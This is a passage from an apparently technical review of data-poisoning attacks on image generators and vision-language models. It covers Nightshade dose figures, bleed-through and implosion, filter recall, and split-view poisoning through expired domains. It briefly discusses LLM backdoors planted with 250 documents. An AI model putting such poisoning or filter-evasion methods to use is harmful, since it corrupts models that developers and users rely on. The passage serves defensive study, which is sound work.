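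Poisons made on other VLMs also worked on LLaVA-1.5, the main target, but less well. In one combination, adding more poison did not reliably increase the success rate.

Xu and colleagues left defences to future work. In principle, a similarity filter that used the same vision encoder might flag the image, since it would compare Trump-like features with a text about Biden. A filter built on a different encoder might fail to flag it, for the same reason that CLIP fails to flag many Nightshade images. The attack also matters for datasets of generated captions, because a poisoned VLM could write the captions.

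### SilentBadDiffusion: true captions on true pictures

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no hidden perturbation. The attack aims to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that was never in its training data. In this scenario, the attacker owns the copyright and wants grounds to sue the company behind the model. One way to get the poison into a dataset is split-view poisoning, which uses expired links.

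Suppose the picture shows a fox in a red coat beside a striped lighthouse, under a paper moon. An AI model lists the main elements and describes each in a phrase, and other software cuts the elements out of the picture. For each phrase, a language model writes new captions that include it, and an image model paints a new scene for each caption. The fox might end up in a supermarket and the moon over a desert. If a new image resembles the original too closely, the attacker makes another.

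Each caption accurately describes its image, which Wang and colleagues required so that the pairs would survive the usual filtering. The images also pass as original work. On average, even the poison most similar to the copyrighted picture was less similar to it than the closest image in the clean data. Comparing $\Phi$ with $f$ would not help a defender, because both encoders process an ordinary picture of a fox in a supermarket. The elements of the copyrighted picture are spread across the whole set of poisons. The model learns these elements and combines them when someone types a prompt that contains all of the phrases.

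The experiments used an average of 118 poisons for each copyrighted picture, with about five elements per picture. With 5,000 clean images in the training set, 25% of the images that the fine-tuned model generated from the combined prompt were copies, according to an automated copy detector. With 60,000 clean images, the rate was 1.13%. That is a poor rate for spoiling everyday prompts, but someone preparing a lawsuit can generate hundreds of images and keep the few that match. The attack does need a fair number of poisons to reach the training set. When only 6 were mixed with 10,000 clean images, the model produced no copies.

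Better models were more vulnerable, at least within one family. When poison made up 10% of the training data, the share of copies rose from 18% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4, then fell to 45% for version 1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the later versions' greater ability to combine several elements of a prompt in one picture, which developers also want for ordinary prompts.

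## How many poisoned images does it take to corrupt one concept?

About 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept in each of the four models that Shan and colleagues attacked. That may not be enough for every model, because clean images of the same concept counteract the poison, and the number needed depends on how many clean images the model trains on.

### How rare a single word is

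To corrupt a single concept, such as "dog", an attacker only has to outweigh the training pairs that teach the model about dogs, not the whole dataset. Any one concept appears in only a small share of a large training set, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. Large text-to-image models used to look too big to poison because traditional attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set, which would be about 120 million images in a set of 600 million pairs.

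LAION-Aesthetic is a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs, and developers often use it for text-to-image models. If every noun in the captions counts as a concept, over 92% of the concepts have a word frequency (the share of captions that contain the word) below 0.04%, or 240,000 pairs.

Word frequency understates how much training data a model has for a concept, since a photo captioned "puppy" also teaches it something about dogs. The researchers therefore also computed semantic frequency, which adds the image-text pairs for words of similar meaning. They counted two words as similar if CLIP's text encoder placed them within a set distance of each other, and they based that cutoff on the distances between known synonyms. Over 92% of concepts had a semantic frequency below 0.2%.

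The paper lists ten words that are common in Midjourney prompts. The table shows six of them, with the last column calculated from the semantic frequency.

| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related pairs among 600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 5.9 million |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 |
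| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 |

When Shan and colleagues ran the dirty-label attack on 15 objects, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt. Semantic frequency, which measures how much data relates to a concept, predicted this better than word frequency, which measures how many captions contain the word. For example, "sculpture" appears in fewer captions than "dragon" but has about nine times as much related data.

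### The doses that worked

Training LD-CC from scratch on its 1 million pairs took the researchers eight days on a data-centre graphics card. They updated the three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, with only 100,000 new pairs each. (An appendix to the paper gives 50,000, which would make the poison's share of the update twice as large.)

For each of the 121 concepts, the researchers generated 1,000 images from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and ran the CLIP-based classifier on them. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, whether the "dog" came out as a cat or a toaster. The classifier gave images from clean models a wrong label less than 8% of the time. The researchers also recruited 185 people online, who each rated 20 images on how accurately the prompt described them. The two lowest of the five ratings counted as a success for the attack.

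| Poison | Model | Number of poisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | LD-CC | 500 | 77% |
| Dirty-label | LD-CC | 1,000 | 92% |
| Dirty-label | Pretrained models | 750 | 85% |
| Dirty-label | Pretrained models | 1,000 | over 90% |
| Nightshade | All four | 50 | 70% to 80% |
| Nightshade | All four | 200 | over 84% |

People were generally harsher judges than the classifier. For the two dirty-label doses on LD-CC, their ratings gave success rates of 82% and 98%.

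Most of Nightshade's effect comes from the first hundred or so images. In one test on SDXL, the success rate was 85% with 100 poisoned images, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300. Another SDXL test with 200 gave 91%, so differences of a few points probably mean little. More elaborate prompts did not help the user much. When the researchers tried several hundred variations, such as a blue dog or a dog in the Amazon rainforest, 89% to 91% of the images still failed.

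The success rate alone understates the damage at low doses, because images that passed the classifier were often bad. The classifier accepted one "dog" with six legs, for example. When Shan and colleagues asked their participants whether the "correct" images were usable, the share fell to 40% with 25 poisons and 20% with 50. Since 20% to 30% of images passed the classifier with 50 poisons, only about 5% of everything the model generated was both correct and usable. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate measurements, and some images from a clean model would be unusable too.

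More recent generators also seem vulnerable. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) report success rates of 94% to 99% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and the newer FLUX. They use a different kind of poison, which misleads the captioning model.

### What 100 poisons compete with

If the 100,000 new pairs for a pretrained model had the same mix of words as LAION-Aesthetic, about 104 of them would be related to "dragon". If 100 poisoned dragon pairs were added, they would make up about half of the new dragon pairs. For "alien", 100 poisons would outnumber the clean new pairs eight to one. For "portrait", 100 poisons added to about 3,280 clean new pairs would make up only 3% of the total.

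The concepts that the researchers attacked were a little more common than "dragon" on average. By their estimate, the pretrained models had learned each one from an average of 986,000 clean pairs. That is about 0.16% of 600 million, which suggests that the update contained about 160 clean pairs per concept. With 200 poisons, most of the update's data on a typical target was poison.

The result is still striking, because the model had already learned the concept from almost 10,000 times as many clean pairs as the 100 poisons. But the update does not train on those older pairs, so only the clean dog pairs in the new data reinforce what the model learned about dogs. If a developer updated the same model with 10 million new pairs, about 10,400 would be related to "dragon", and 100 poisons would be about 1% of that number. The tests with 100,000 pairs do not show whether so small a share would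 be enough to corrupt the concept.

For LD-CC, the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues varied the number of clean pairs related to the target concept and measured how many poisons it took to reach a 90% success rate. The number of poisons grew linearly, at about 2% of the related clean pairs. A plot in Shan's dissertation runs from 5,000 related pairs, where 2% is 100 poisons, to 100,000, where it is 2,000.

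The 2% threshold is only approximate. LD-CC's ordinary training data contained an average of 2,260 pairs related to each concept, so 2% would be about 45 poisons, but 50 poisons had a success rate of only 70% to 80% in the main tests. A dirty-label attack still needs much more than 2%. On the same model, one reached 92% success with 1,000 false captions, equal to 44% of the related clean data.

If a developer trained a model from scratch on all 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic and the 2% rule still held, corrupting "alien" would take about 1,400 poisons, "dragon" about 12,500 and "portrait" about 390,000. These figures are extrapolations. The 72,000 pairs related to "alien" fall within the range on Shan's plot, but LD-CC's training set was about 1/600 the size of LAION-Aesthetic. "Dragon" has six times as many related pairs as the highest point on the plot, and "portrait" has almost 200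 times as many.

If the rule holds, the poison's share of the dataset stays tiny, at about 0.002% for "dragon", but the number of images is no longer small. At a minute and a half each, 390,000 poisons would take one graphics card more than a year to make. Many contributors could share that work, but in the experiments, all the poisons for a word had the same destination concept. If one group of artists turned dogs into cats and another turned them into toasters, their poisons would partly work against each other, so the artists would probably need more of them.

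The 2% rule also doesn't hold for continued training, whichever clean data one counts. For the average target, 2% of the 986,000 original pairs would be almost 20,000 poisons, but about 100 were enough. For the roughly 160 new pairs alone, 2% would be about 3 poisons, which is almost certainly too few.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

If the 2% rule is right, a dataset ten times as large with the same mix of words needs ten times as much poison. But research on other kinds of model has found that a roughly fixed number of poisons works however large the dataset is.

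The clearest example comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker chooses. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the same success rate at every size. The larger models trained on more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

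Researchers had proposed the same idea earlier for models like CLIP. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes an attack meant to make a model misclassify one particular image. Three poisons among 3 million pairs achieved this 40% of the time. The paper concludes that a dataset five times as large was not much harder to poison, but in its example, 15 poisons among 15 million pairs succeeded only 20% of the time. Because five times as many poisons worked half as often, this is weak evidence that the number of poisons needed stays fixed as the dataset grows.

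Later work tested larger datasets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) simulated split-view poisoning, in which the attacker can swap images but not captions. Replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, changed a model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons the text side of CLIP's training data, held the share of poison constant while the dataset grew. The success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisons, then levelled off, so it depended on more than the share of poison.

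These findings may be compatible with the 2% rule, because clean data counteracts some attacks more than others. A backdoor trigger or one particular photo hardly ever occurs in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to weaken the poison. But every additional clean photo of a dog teaches the model what "dog" means. If so, an attack on a common word must poison a certain share of that word's data, while an attack on something that hardly ever occurs in clean data needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples. This is an inference from separate experiments on different kinds of model, but it would explain why neither group of results carries over to the other.

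There is less evidence on image generators themselves. The closest to a direct test is Wang and colleagues' attack, which spreads the elements of a copyrighted picture over many poisons. Twelve times as much clean data cut the share of copies from 25% to about 1%, even though the clean images weren't chosen to correct any particular word.

Other recent studies report only the percentage of training images that were poisoned, not the number. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which makes SDXL add a logo to its images without any trigger, tested training sets with 25%, 50% and 100% poison. *Parasite* (2025) reports that a backdoor worked when 5% of the training images carried it, and that image quality collapsed at 45%. In a dataset of fixed size, the number and percentage of poisoned images rise together, so results like these can't show which of the two matters.

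Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence from ordinary learning, without poisoned images. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, they estimated how many pictures of a person or an art style a model needs before it can imitate them. Training a series of models would have been far too expensive, so they used existing versions of Stable Diffusion whose training data are public. For several hundred names, they counted the pictures in the training data, generated new images, and measured how closely these resembled the real person or style. They then looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped.

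For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, trained on 2.3 billion image-text pairs, the jump came at 364 poisoned images for celebrities, 234 for politicians, 198 for modern art styles and 112 for classical ones. For version 2.1, trained on 5.85 billion pairs, the thresholds were 527, 369, 241 and 185. The dataset was about 2.5 times as large, and the thresholds were 1.2 to 1.7 times as high. That falls between no increase, which we would expect if corruption took a fixed number of images, and a 2.5-fold increase, which we would expect if it took a fixed share of the dataset. But the versions also use different text encoders, which Verma and colleagues think is the more likely cause of the higher thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show how the threshold depends on dataset size.

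A few hundred pictures among billions can teach a model a name, at least when few other pictures have that name. Some pictures contribute more than others. One celebrity had 706 pictures in the data, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her badly. Nightshade's designers relied on the same effect when they chose captions and destination images that focus on one thing.

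### Why five images were enough in another study

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), Wu, Yu and colleagues corrupted Stable Diffusion 2 with 5 to 20 images. To make the harmless prompt "a photo of a cat" produce hateful memes, they created dirty-label poisons by pairing this caption with variants of a meme.

The researchers measured how closely the generated images resembled the meme, using the image encoder of BLIP, a CLIP-like model. After training on five poisoned images, the similarity was 77% for an antisemitic caricature but only 53% for Pepe the Frog. With 20, the attack worked for all four memes they tried.

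We can infer very little from these numbers about what it takes to poison a web crawl, because the attacker in this study controls the training, for instance as someone who uploads a corrupted model for others to download. The training set contained only poison, and the model went through it 40 times, so 20 poisons meant 800 exposures to a meme captioned as a cat, with no real cats in between. This setup is closer to a hobbyist fine-tuning a model on 20 paintings than to an artist hoping a crawler will pick up a few altered pictures.

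The study is more useful for showing how much the number of poisoned images needed depends on the pair of concepts. With five images of Pepe the Frog, the similarity reached 85% when the target was "cartoon frog" and 49% when it was "dog". Nightshade's tests used destination concepts unrelated to the target, so they avoided the easiest cases.

More poison also made the attack easier to notice. Wu, Yu and colleagues generated images for 2,000 ordinary prompts and used FID to measure how far these were from real photos. The clean model scored 40. In one example, the poisoned model scored 47 with five poisons and 160 with 50, so with 50 it was visibly failing at many subjects besides cats.

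### Whether the damage wears off

Developers may keep training a model long after the attacker stops posting poisoned images. To test whether this undoes the poisoning, Shan and colleagues poisoned a Stable Diffusion 2 model with 500 samples, then trained it further on randomly chosen clean image-text pairs. After 200,000 clean pairs, the attack success rate was still 84%.

Very little of that clean data was about the poisoned concept. At the average frequency of 0.16%, 200,000 random pairs would include about 330 related to the target, fewer than the 500 poisons. The dose was also about five times what Nightshade needs to succeed. A model might recover faster if it were poisoned with only 100 samples, or if its developer went on to train it on millions of new pairs.

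Wu, Yu and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind. They took a model that produced a hateful meme for "cat" and fine-tuned it on 10 pictures of the car from the film *Cars*, with a caption about a cartoon automobile. The model learned to draw the car but still produced the meme for "cat", with a similarity of over 75%. This is unsurprising, since the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with cats.

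The same researchers recommend fine-tuning the model on the affected prompt paired with correct pictures, a more promising repair that neither persistence test tried. The developer would first have to know which prompt to repair, and Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest collecting user feedback to find out.

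## How far does the damage spread beyond the targeted word?

Poison aimed at "dog" also spoils images generated from prompts for "puppy" and "husky", which Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. This rules out the easiest workaround, swapping the poisoned word for a synonym before the prompt reaches the model. When only one concept is attacked, the damage is weaker for words less closely related to it, and unrelated words are mostly safe. But when poisoners attack hundreds of concepts at once, the damage reaches unrelated words too.

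### Neighbouring words

Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in SDXL, prompted the model for about 2,000 concepts, and sorted the results by the distance between each concept's text vector and the target's. They counted words within a distance of 4.8 as related. The last three columns give the share of images that failed to match the prompt.

| Distance from the target | Concepts at that distance | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
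|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The bottom row is no worse than a clean model, since the classifier also rejects up to 8% of a clean model's images. In the other rows, extra poison has more effect as the distance grows, so past a certain dose it mainly widens the damage. Going from 100 to 300 poisons adds 12 points for the target, which was already failing, but 33 points for words at a distance of 6 to 9.

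The damage probably spreads because the generator works from a word's vector rather than the word itself. "Dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors, so training that changes the model's response to one also changes its response to the other. Martin and colleagues give much the same explanation.

Distance between words doesn't explain every case of spread. The text encoder places "a dragon" far from "fantasy art", because one is a creature and the other a genre, but the two often go together. After 200 poisons against "fantasy art", SDXL also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt didn't mention fantasy. Van Gogh's style, which is unrelated to fantasy art, was largely unaffected.

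Shan and colleagues then ran a larger test with 195 artists and 28 styles. They poisoned a style such as cubism and prompted the model with only an artist's name, as in "a painting by Picasso". With 100 poisons, 77% to 81% of the images failed, depending on the model, and with 200, 91% to 96% failed. Presumably the models rely partly on what they have learned about cubism to imitate Picasso. Poisoning a genre might therefore give some protection to artists who worry about people typing their names into prompts.

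Damage also spreads to related concepts in concept erasure, where a developer edits a trained model so that it can no longer draw something, such as a cup. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "cup" also cut accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% with every erasure method tested. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes similar damage in a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that related concepts can degrade even when the edit is confined to one region of the picture.

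*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept mostly harms related concepts, as poisoning one with Nightshade does. The two exceptions, "bell cote" and "oboe", were sensitive to the erasure of any concept, and the model drew them correctly only about 60% of the time before erasure. Erasure methods generally try to spare other concepts but still damage them, so bleed-through probably results from how these models store concepts rather than from something specific to Nightshade.

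### Many attacks on one model

Two attacks can coexist in one model. Shan and colleagues used 100 poisons to make the model draw cats when prompted for dogs, and another 100 to make it produce impressionism when prompted for fantasy art. A prompt containing both "dog" and "fantasy art" produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

With hundreds of attacks, the whole model deteriorates. The researchers picked nouns at random, added 100 poisons for each, and tested the models on 20,000 ordinary prompts. They measured FID, where lower is better, and the average CLIP score between prompts and their images. The poison shares in the table are calculated from 100,000 clean pairs for SDXL and 1 million for LD-CC, the model they trained from scratch.

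| Concepts poisoned | SDXL: poison share | SDXL: CLIP score | SDXL: FID | LD-CC: poison share | LD-CC: CLIP score | LD-CC: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | – | – | – | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL performed worse than an image generator from 2017, which scored 0.26 and 35.5 on the same measures. SDXL's pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" were visibly degraded, though nobody had attacked those words. With 500 or more poisoned concepts, its pictures looked like random noise. Images of pure noise scored 0.20 and 49.4.

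The collapse of SDXL took far more poison than an attack on one word. With 100 poisons for each of 250 concepts, SDXL trained on 25,000 poisons and 100,000 clean pairs, so a fifth of the data in the update was poisoned. (It would be a third if the 50,000 clean pairs given in the paper's appendix is the right figure.) In a single attack, 100 poisons make up about 0.1% of the data. Researchers used to think any poisoning attack would need to poison roughly a fifth of the data, so the collapse of SDXL is in a way less surprising than the corruption of a single word.

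The LD-CC results are harder to explain by the amount of poison alone, because the model's CLIP score fell to 0.24 when poison was less than 5% of the data. When poison was 9% of the data for both models, SDXL had 100 poisoned concepts and scored 0.27, while LD-CC had 1,000 and scored 0.22. This suggests that the number of different concepts matters as well as the amount of poison, though the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

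### Why the whole model fails

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues suggest that a model first generates coarse features, such as a medium-sized animal, and then refines them into a dog. Many concepts share these coarse features, so enough separate attacks could gradually degrade them.

Members of the same laboratory later developed a fuller theory. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, call the collapse "implosion" and treat training as a matching problem between a map of captions and a map of images. They define a quantity called alignment difficulty, which estimates how hard a dataset of $N$ pairs is to learn:

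$$AD = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D(x_i, s_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\bigl|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(s_i,s_k)\bigr|$$

Each $D$ is a CLIP distance between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a weight they set at 0.8. The first term is the average mismatch between an image $x_i$ and its own caption $s_i$. The second measures how much the distances between images differ from the distances between their captions. A cat photo captioned "dog" can raise the first term because it doesn't match its caption, and the second because it is close to other cat photos captioned "cat".

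Poisoning one concept hardly changes this quantity. If poison makes up 1% of the data, the first term can rise by at most 0.008, and the second changes even less. The poisoned dataset is about as easy to learn as a clean one, and the model learns the false association cleanly. Ding and colleagues tested this on five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with one poisoned concept. Only 12% of the images for the target passed their accuracy check, compared with 83% for 500 other words. They describe the influence on other words as minimal, although 90% passed with the clean model.

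Poisoning more concepts raises the difficulty, if each concept gets the same number of poisons. Ding and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting where concepts don't overlap. They conjecture that the model collapses because, beyond some level of difficulty, no practical model can fit all the conflicting pairs, so the model learns a weighted average of each word's associated images. An average of a dog, a cat and a toaster isn't recognizable as any object. The theory can't predict the level of difficulty at which collapse occurs.

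In the main experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained further on 50,000 image-text pairs, with only 40 poisons per concept. An image passed if its CLIP score was above 0.236, a threshold that 90% of the clean model's images met.

| Poison | Concepts poisoned | Alignment difficulty | Images passing, untargeted words | Images passing, targeted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.441 | 90% | – |
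| Clean-label | 100 | 0.446 | 72% | 81% |
| Clean-label | 250 | 0.453 | 63% | 60% |
| Clean-label | 500 | 0.465 | 55% | 58% |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 0.470 | 66% | 64% |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 0.515 | 44% | 43% |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 0.592 | 34% | 37% |

For each type of poison, accuracy falls as difficulty rises, as the theory predicts. This pattern doesn't hold across the two types, since clean-label poison at a difficulty of 0.465 did more damage than dirty-label poison at 0.470. One probable reason is that the formula computes difficulty from CLIP's vectors, which Nightshade's perturbations barely move, while the generator trains on the features in $\Phi$. If so, the formula underestimates how hard clean-label poison makes the generator's task.

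These results also don't show whether the damage depends on the number of poisoned concepts or the total amount of poison, because the two rise together. At 500 concepts, 40% of the training data was poison. A smaller experiment by Ding and colleagues helps a little. They trained models on CIFAR10, which contains tiny images in ten classes. With eight classes poisoned and about a third of the data false, the model still drew the two untouched classes correctly 87% of the time, compared with 96% for a clean model. They think ten simple classes are too few for the associations to become badly entangled. The numbers are erratic, though, since accuracy on the untouched classes was only 62% when two classes were poisoned.

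Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study shared models that several people modify in turn, each adding backdoors, in *Awakening the Hydra*. They attribute implosion to two kinds of interference. One word may become linked to several incompatible images, for example when attackers choose different destination concepts for it. The cross-attention layers may also link several poisoned concepts to the same region of a picture.

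Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In the main test, eight attackers each had a separate set of word pairs, so direct conflicts over one word were probably rare. Nightshade still did broad damage. Human raters judged 83% of the images for ordinary prompts correct with 50 poisoned pairs and 59% with 500. FID stayed between 20 and 22, close to the clean model's 18.7, so the pictures were often wrong but, unlike SDXL's, did not turn into noise.

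Wang, Zhang and colleagues' own attack left 97% of ordinary prompts correct with the same 500 pairs. Their attacker controls the training and gives the backdoors trigger words, so the false associations compete less with the ordinary meanings. Since a model can evidently hold 500 false associations without collapsing, conflict between associations is a better explanation than lack of capacity.

### What a defender can look for

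Bleed-through gives a defender more chances to notice an attack. In the SDXL test with 100 poisons, the target and its 18 closest neighbours were all in groups with average failure rates of at least 69%. If a developer tests a random tenth of the 2,000 concepts, the sample has only a 10% chance of including the target, but about an 87% chance of including at least one of those 19 words. Testing the neighbours of a word that failed could then lead the developer to the target.

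A cluster of failures doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data, because a developer who erases a concept for safety can produce the same pattern. Words the model never drew well, like "oboe", are also poor indicators, since almost any change may affect them. Comparing the model with an earlier version would rule out some of these false alarms.

Checking only the targeted word misses most of the harm. With 200 poisons in the SDXL test, the extra failures among the 70 concepts within a distance of 9 of the target equal about 30 words failing completely, compared with one for the target itself. (This counts every word equally, though people use some in prompts far more than others.) When attackers combine weak doses, the targeted words can fail less often than the rest. In Ding and colleagues' experiment with 100 clean-label concepts, 81% of images for targeted words passed, compared with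 72% for untargeted words.

An imploded model is also hard to repair. Ding and colleagues further trained the model with 500 clean-label concepts, which passed 57% of the time overall, on clean pairs. It reached 70% after 10,000 pairs but only 73% after 30,000, far from the original 90%. They recommend reverting to the last clean version, which works only if the developer has kept one and can tell when the poison came in.

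## How much of the poison does a similarity filter remove?

A CLIP similarity filter removes most dirty-label poison but only about half of Nightshade's images, and the rest are often enough to corrupt a concept. Developers would rather catch the poison before training because a poisoned model is hard to repair.

### What the filter caught

Shan and colleagues made 300 poisons for each concept under attack and set a CLIP score threshold that flagged 10% of clean pairs from LAION. They removed everything the filter flagged, trained on the rest, and measured how often the attack still worked.

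Three numbers measure how well a similarity filter performs. Recall is the share of the poison it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poison.

The filter had a recall of 89% and a precision of 91% against dirty-label poison, but recall fell to 47% and precision to 63% against Nightshade. Removing the flagged pairs lowered Nightshade's attack success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

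The drop is small because Nightshade needs fewer than 300 poisons. A filter with 47% recall removes 141 of the 300 and leaves 159. In the earlier tests on SDXL, 200 poisons worked nearly as well as 300, so losing almost half makes little difference.

The same filter removes a much larger share of dirty-label poisons, which pair images with false captions. Only 33 of 300 would survive, and the attack needs several hundred. If a filter has recall $r$, an attacker must post $1/(1-r)$ times as many poisons to get the same number through. That factor is 1.9 for Nightshade, so getting 100 images through takes about 190 posts. For dirty-label poisons it is about 9, so getting 750 pairs through takes about 6,800 posts.

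The clean pairs came from LAION, as did the photos and captions that Shan and colleagues turned into poison, so all of the originals had already passed LAION's own similarity filter. The 47% is therefore roughly what a second, stricter filter adds. It doesn't show how many Nightshade images would fall below LAION's threshold of 0.28 when a crawler first collects them.

### Why precision would be far lower on the web

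A precision of 63% suggests that most flagged pairs are poison. In a real crawl, hardly any would be. Suppose that 100,000 pairs include 300 Nightshade images, and that the filter has the same recall and false-positive rate as in the test. It flags 141 poisons, but it also flags 10% of the 99,700 clean pairs, or 9,970. Its precision is then

$$\frac{141}{141 + 9{,}970} \approx 1.4\%.$$

Precision fell because clean pairs now vastly outnumber poisons, not because the filter got worse. Given the published rates, a precision of 63% requires a test set with fewer than three clean pairs per poison, and the 91% for dirty-label poison requires slightly more poison than clean data. Web crawls have a much larger share of clean pairs than either.

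Low precision would matter a great deal to anyone reviewing the flagged pairs by hand or blocking the people who posted them. A reviewer could check all 10,111 flagged pairs and pick out the false captions, but a Nightshade image would look like an ordinary picture with a true caption.

Losing harmless pairs matters less to someone who only wants a clean training set. Builders of web datasets already throw away most of what they collect, so they can tolerate discarding 9,970 harmless pairs to remove 141 harmful ones. The problem is that the filter leaves another 159 harmful pairs in the dataset.

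### How much recall would be enough

Shan and colleagues found that even 25 poisons made many of a model's pictures unusable. To cut 300 poisons to 25, a filter must remove 92% of them. If attackers post 1,000, it must remove 97.5%.

Raising the filter's threshold catches more poison but also discards more clean pairs. The published test gives results for only one threshold. A rough estimate for other thresholds assumes that the scores of clean pairs and Nightshade pairs follow bell curves of the same width. The two published rates then put the average Nightshade pair about 1.2 standard deviations below the average clean pair. Under this assumption, a threshold that caught 92% of the Nightshade pairs would discard nearly 60% of the clean data, compared with about 14% for one that caught 92% of pairs with false captions.

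Losing 60% of the data may be tolerable, since Maini and colleagues' image recognition model lost little accuracy when a stricter CLIP threshold halved its training data. But the loss of variety might harm an image generator more. Poisoners who check their CLIP scores before posting could also adapt if curators changed their thresholds, so the poison might not stay 1.2 standard deviations below the rest.

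### Loss, frequency and gradients

Shan and colleagues tried three other ways to find the poison. They assumed a well-informed defender, who knows how Nightshade works and has the same open model that the poisoner used. Two of these checks, like the similarity filter, score each pair separately:

| Check | Poison | Recall | False-positive rate | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Dirty-label | 89% | 10% | – |
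| CLIP score | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | under 4 points |
| Training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | under 5 points |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | under 32% | 10% | – |

Training loss is the error that training tries to lower. A clean model should make large errors on a pair that links the word "dog" to the features of a cat, so the trainer runs every pair through such a model and drops those with the highest loss. Recall was again 47%, although this filter might be expected to beat a CLIP score because the generator computes its loss from $\Phi(x)$, where Nightshade's perturbation has its effect. Shan and colleagues attribute the result to the clean data, which is so varied and noisy that much of it has a high loss too. They warn that unusual clean images help a model with rare cases, so dropping them would probably make the model worse.

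(They report a precision of 73% for this check, against 63% for the CLIP score. With the same recall and the same false-positive rate, that difference can only come from a different mix of clean and poisoned pairs in the test.)

The third check flags concepts whose frequency suddenly increases. Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, repeated this for a total of ten times, and found that on average more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisons to LD-CC's training data changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the poisoned concepts. A cutoff low enough to catch the poison would therefore also flag many unpoisoned concepts.

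Using a single cutoff for every word makes this check crude, though. LD-CC's training data had an average of 2,260 pairs related to each target. Random sampling would typically change that count by about 50, so an extra 300 would stand out clearly. The large chance differences probably come from rare words. The increase would be proportionally larger in continued training, where an update of 100,000 pairs contains about 160 related to a typical target, and 300 poisons would nearly triple that number.

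The more serious objection is that real frequencies vary with the news, trends and the country where the data comes from, as Shan and colleagues point out. A popular film about dragons could triple the number of dragon pictures without any attack. Even when the alarm is right, it identifies only a word, and the trainer still has to work out which of that word's pairs are poison. It might still be worth running to choose words for closer inspection.

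The gradient check looks at the update that each pair would make to the model's weights. Shan and colleagues mixed 1% poison into a training set and used a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns where most of the data lies and flags whatever falls outside. It found less than 32% of the poison, plausibly because Nightshade's strength comes from many updates pointing the same way. A program that looks for isolated outliers may not flag a tight group of similar updates.

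Combining the CLIP score, loss and gradient checks would still leave enough poison to spoil most images of the target. If the checks made independent mistakes and the trainer dropped every pair that any of them flagged, about 57 of 300 poisons would survive and 27% of the clean data would be lost. In practice, the checks would probably tend to miss the same poisons, so more than 57 would survive.

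### When the file changes after the check

All of these checks assume that the trainer receives the same file that the curator scored. That isn't guaranteed with a list of links like LAION's, because a split-view attacker can swap the picture at an address after it has been scored.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found that 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. COYO-700M, another collection of links, took nearly a year to build, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

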